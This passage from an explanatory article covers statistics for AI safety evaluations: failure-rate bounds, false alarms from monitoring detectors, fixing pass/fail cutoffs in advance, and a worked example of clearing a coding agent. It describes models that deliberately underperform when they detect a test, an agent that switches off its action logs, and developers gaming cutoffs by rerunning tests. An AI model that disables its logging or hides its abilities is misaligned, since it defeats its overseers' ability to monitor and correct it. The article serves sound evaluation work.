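| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

Doctors face the same problem with complications that no patient has had yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical researchers who recommend reporting the highest rate compatible with the data instead of implying that the risk is zero. The lowest compatible rate doesn't help because, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the standard interval starts at zero whenever a test finds no failures, so its lower end can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that rarely does.

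These limits assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running ten prompts 30 times each shows how the model handles those ten prompts, but gives little evidence about others. Running each prompt only once gives little evidence about how often the model fails on that prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that testing prompts once or a few times substantially underestimates how often models fail.

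Adding more prompts is not always enough to justify a cutoff. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a result of no harmful responses on 520 prompts distinguishes a given harm rate from half that rate. Such a result is about 14 times as likely at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. After auditing eight sets of safety tests, Kaur concludes that they are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

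A test that better distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones can make up for a small number of runs. In Kaur's example, a team of testers gets harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time, so a single failure is nine times as likely with the safe model. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence if the dangerous model's harm rate were 0.1% and the safe one's half that. But if the team succeeded 90% of the time against both models, a failure would be no evidence of which one it had tested, so a high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative.

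### When most alarms are false

A detector that works well in tests can be wrong about most of the conversations it flags in use. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 conversations, 10 of which are bad. Its detector catches 90% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would then flag 9 bad conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones.

| | Bad (10) | Harmless (99,990) |
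|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 98,990 |

Only 9 of about 1,009 flags (0.9%) are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of bad and harmless conversations, 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. An evaluator who reports only the 99% figure badly misleads users about how often a flag is correct.

Whether a 0.9% chance that a conversation is bad justifies a response depends on the response. Even if missing a bad conversation is 99 times as bad as suspending an innocent user, the cutoff for suspending the account is 1%, so a 0.9% chance isn't quite enough. Having someone read the conversation may well be justified. If reading it takes $5 of staff time and finding a bad conversation is worth $5,000, reading pays whenever the chance exceeds 0.1%. Reading 1,000 conversations that each have a 0.9% chance of being bad would cost about $5,000 and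 find about nine bad ones.

A second detector with the same error rates could reduce the number of flagged conversations to read. If its errors were independent of the first one's, it would flag about eight of the nine bad conversations and ten of the 1,000 harmless ones, so about 45% of the conversations flagged by both detectors would be bad. In practice, two detectors often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

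### Fixing the cutoffs in advance

An evaluator who sees the results first can nearly always find a defensible cutoff that gives the answer they want. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* therefore recommends agreeing on capability thresholds while designing the test. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state which scores would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they chose these ranges before or after the test. Zieky and Perie extend the principle to minor choices, such as how to smooth an uneven curve. If a cutoff proves mistaken, the evaluator can report the result under both the old and new cutoffs, then use the new one from the next model onwards.

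Two cutoffs are often better than one. The model passes if it scores below the lower cutoff, a score above the upper cutoff is a positive result, and anything in between is undetermined. The plan has to specify what happens after an undetermined result, or a company could treat every one as permission to continue. Under the cost rule, safeguards should stay in place as long as the probability of danger is above the level at which acting is worthwhile.

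#### Trying other choices

After the test, the evaluator can run a sweep, repeating the analysis with other cutoffs to see whether the conclusion changes. The evaluator can also vary other choices. For example, three judge models, three alignment cutoffs and two ways of counting borderline answers make 18 analyses. If the model exceeds the acceptable rate in all 18, the conclusion doesn't depend on these choices. If it exceeds the rate in only ten, the evaluator should find out which choice makes the difference. The evaluator shouldn't just go by the majority result, because the analyses all use the same data and some may be much less reasonable than others.

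For each comparison, *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* reports separately whether misbehaviour rose or fell, whether all three repeats agreed, and whether the confidence interval excludes zero. A single yes or no could hide that a large average effect reversed in one of the repeats.

#### Aiming just below the line

Developers who know the cutoff can aim for it, for example by repeating a test until the model passes. Suppose a model's true score is two points above the highest acceptable score, and random variation in the test has a standard deviation of three points. The model passes a single run about 25% of the time. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the lowest score, the model has about a 95% chance of passing. Counting every run, including runs on earlier versions of the model, prevents this.

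A developer can also train a model on material similar to the test until its score falls below the cutoff, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. An outside evaluator can make this harder by publishing the cutoff but keeping the test questions secret. A safety margin also helps, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies often leave out the margins that regulatory documents require. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts a weaker cutoff, its competitors come under pressure to match it.

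A model might deliberately score below the cutoff when it detects a test. Repeating the test won't reveal this if the model recognizes it every time. The evaluator needs tests that look like ordinary work, or methods such as fine-tuning that can bring out abilities the model is hiding.

### An example from start to finish

Suppose a company must decide whether to let its coding agent run commands on the company's servers without human approval. The company worries that the agent will switch off the logs of its actions when logging slows it down.

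Keeping the approvals for another three months would cost $1 million. The company estimates that they would prevent $49 million in harm if the agent is unsafe. By the cost rule, the company should keep them if the probability that the agent is unsafe exceeds 1/50, or 2%.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the company considers only two kinds of agent. An unsafe agent switches off the logs in 1% of the tasks where they slow it down, and an acceptable one does so in 0.1%. One of the company's last five agents was unsafe, so it starts with a 20% probability that the agent is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4.

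A judge model scores each transcript, and people read the ones it flags as suspicious. The company chooses the judge's cutoff using transcripts from control agents, some of which it trained to switch off logs. Reading a flagged transcript takes little effort, so the company picks a low cutoff, at which the judge flags 98 of 100 known cases. The two missed cases make too little difference to include in the calculation.

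The company thinks there is a 10% chance that an unsafe agent would recognize artificial tasks and behave like an acceptable one. Because of that chance, even an unlimited number of clean runs couldn't bring the probability that the agent is unsafe below 2.4%. The company therefore mixes the test tasks into the agent's real work while the approvals are still in place, which it estimates lowers the chance of recognition to 2%. It prepares 600 tasks, plus 600 in reserve.

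If the agent switches off the logs *k* times in 600 tasks, the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" against "acceptable" is

0.02 + 0.98 × 10^*k* × (0.99/0.999)^(600 − *k*)

The first term covers an unsafe agent that recognizes the test. Multiplying the ratio by the starting odds of 1 to 4 gives these probabilities:

| Times the agent switches off the logs | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% |
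| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 92% |

Under the cost rule, either zero cases or one would clear the agent. But with one case, the probability would be above 2% if the company had started from 25% instead of 20%. The company therefore sets its cutoffs so that zero cases clears the agent, one or two is undetermined, and three or more means keeping the approvals and retraining the agent. If the result is undetermined, the company keeps the approvals while it runs the reserve tasks once, and lifts the approvals only if there are no more than two cases in all 1,200 tasks. It gives this plan to an outside auditor and never shows the tasks to the team that trains the agent.

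The agent switches off the logs once in the first 600 tasks and never in the reserve tasks. One case in 1,200 tasks gives a probability of 0.5%, so the company lifts the approval requirement.

The company then changes one assumption at a time. The decision stays the same if the starting probability is at most 50%, if a miss is less than about 198 times as bad as a false alarm, or if the chance that an unsafe agent recognizes the test is at most about 8%. The last assumption is the weakest, because the company's figure of 2% is largely a guess. If mixing the tasks into real work made no difference and the chance of recognition were still 10%, the company should have kept the approvals.
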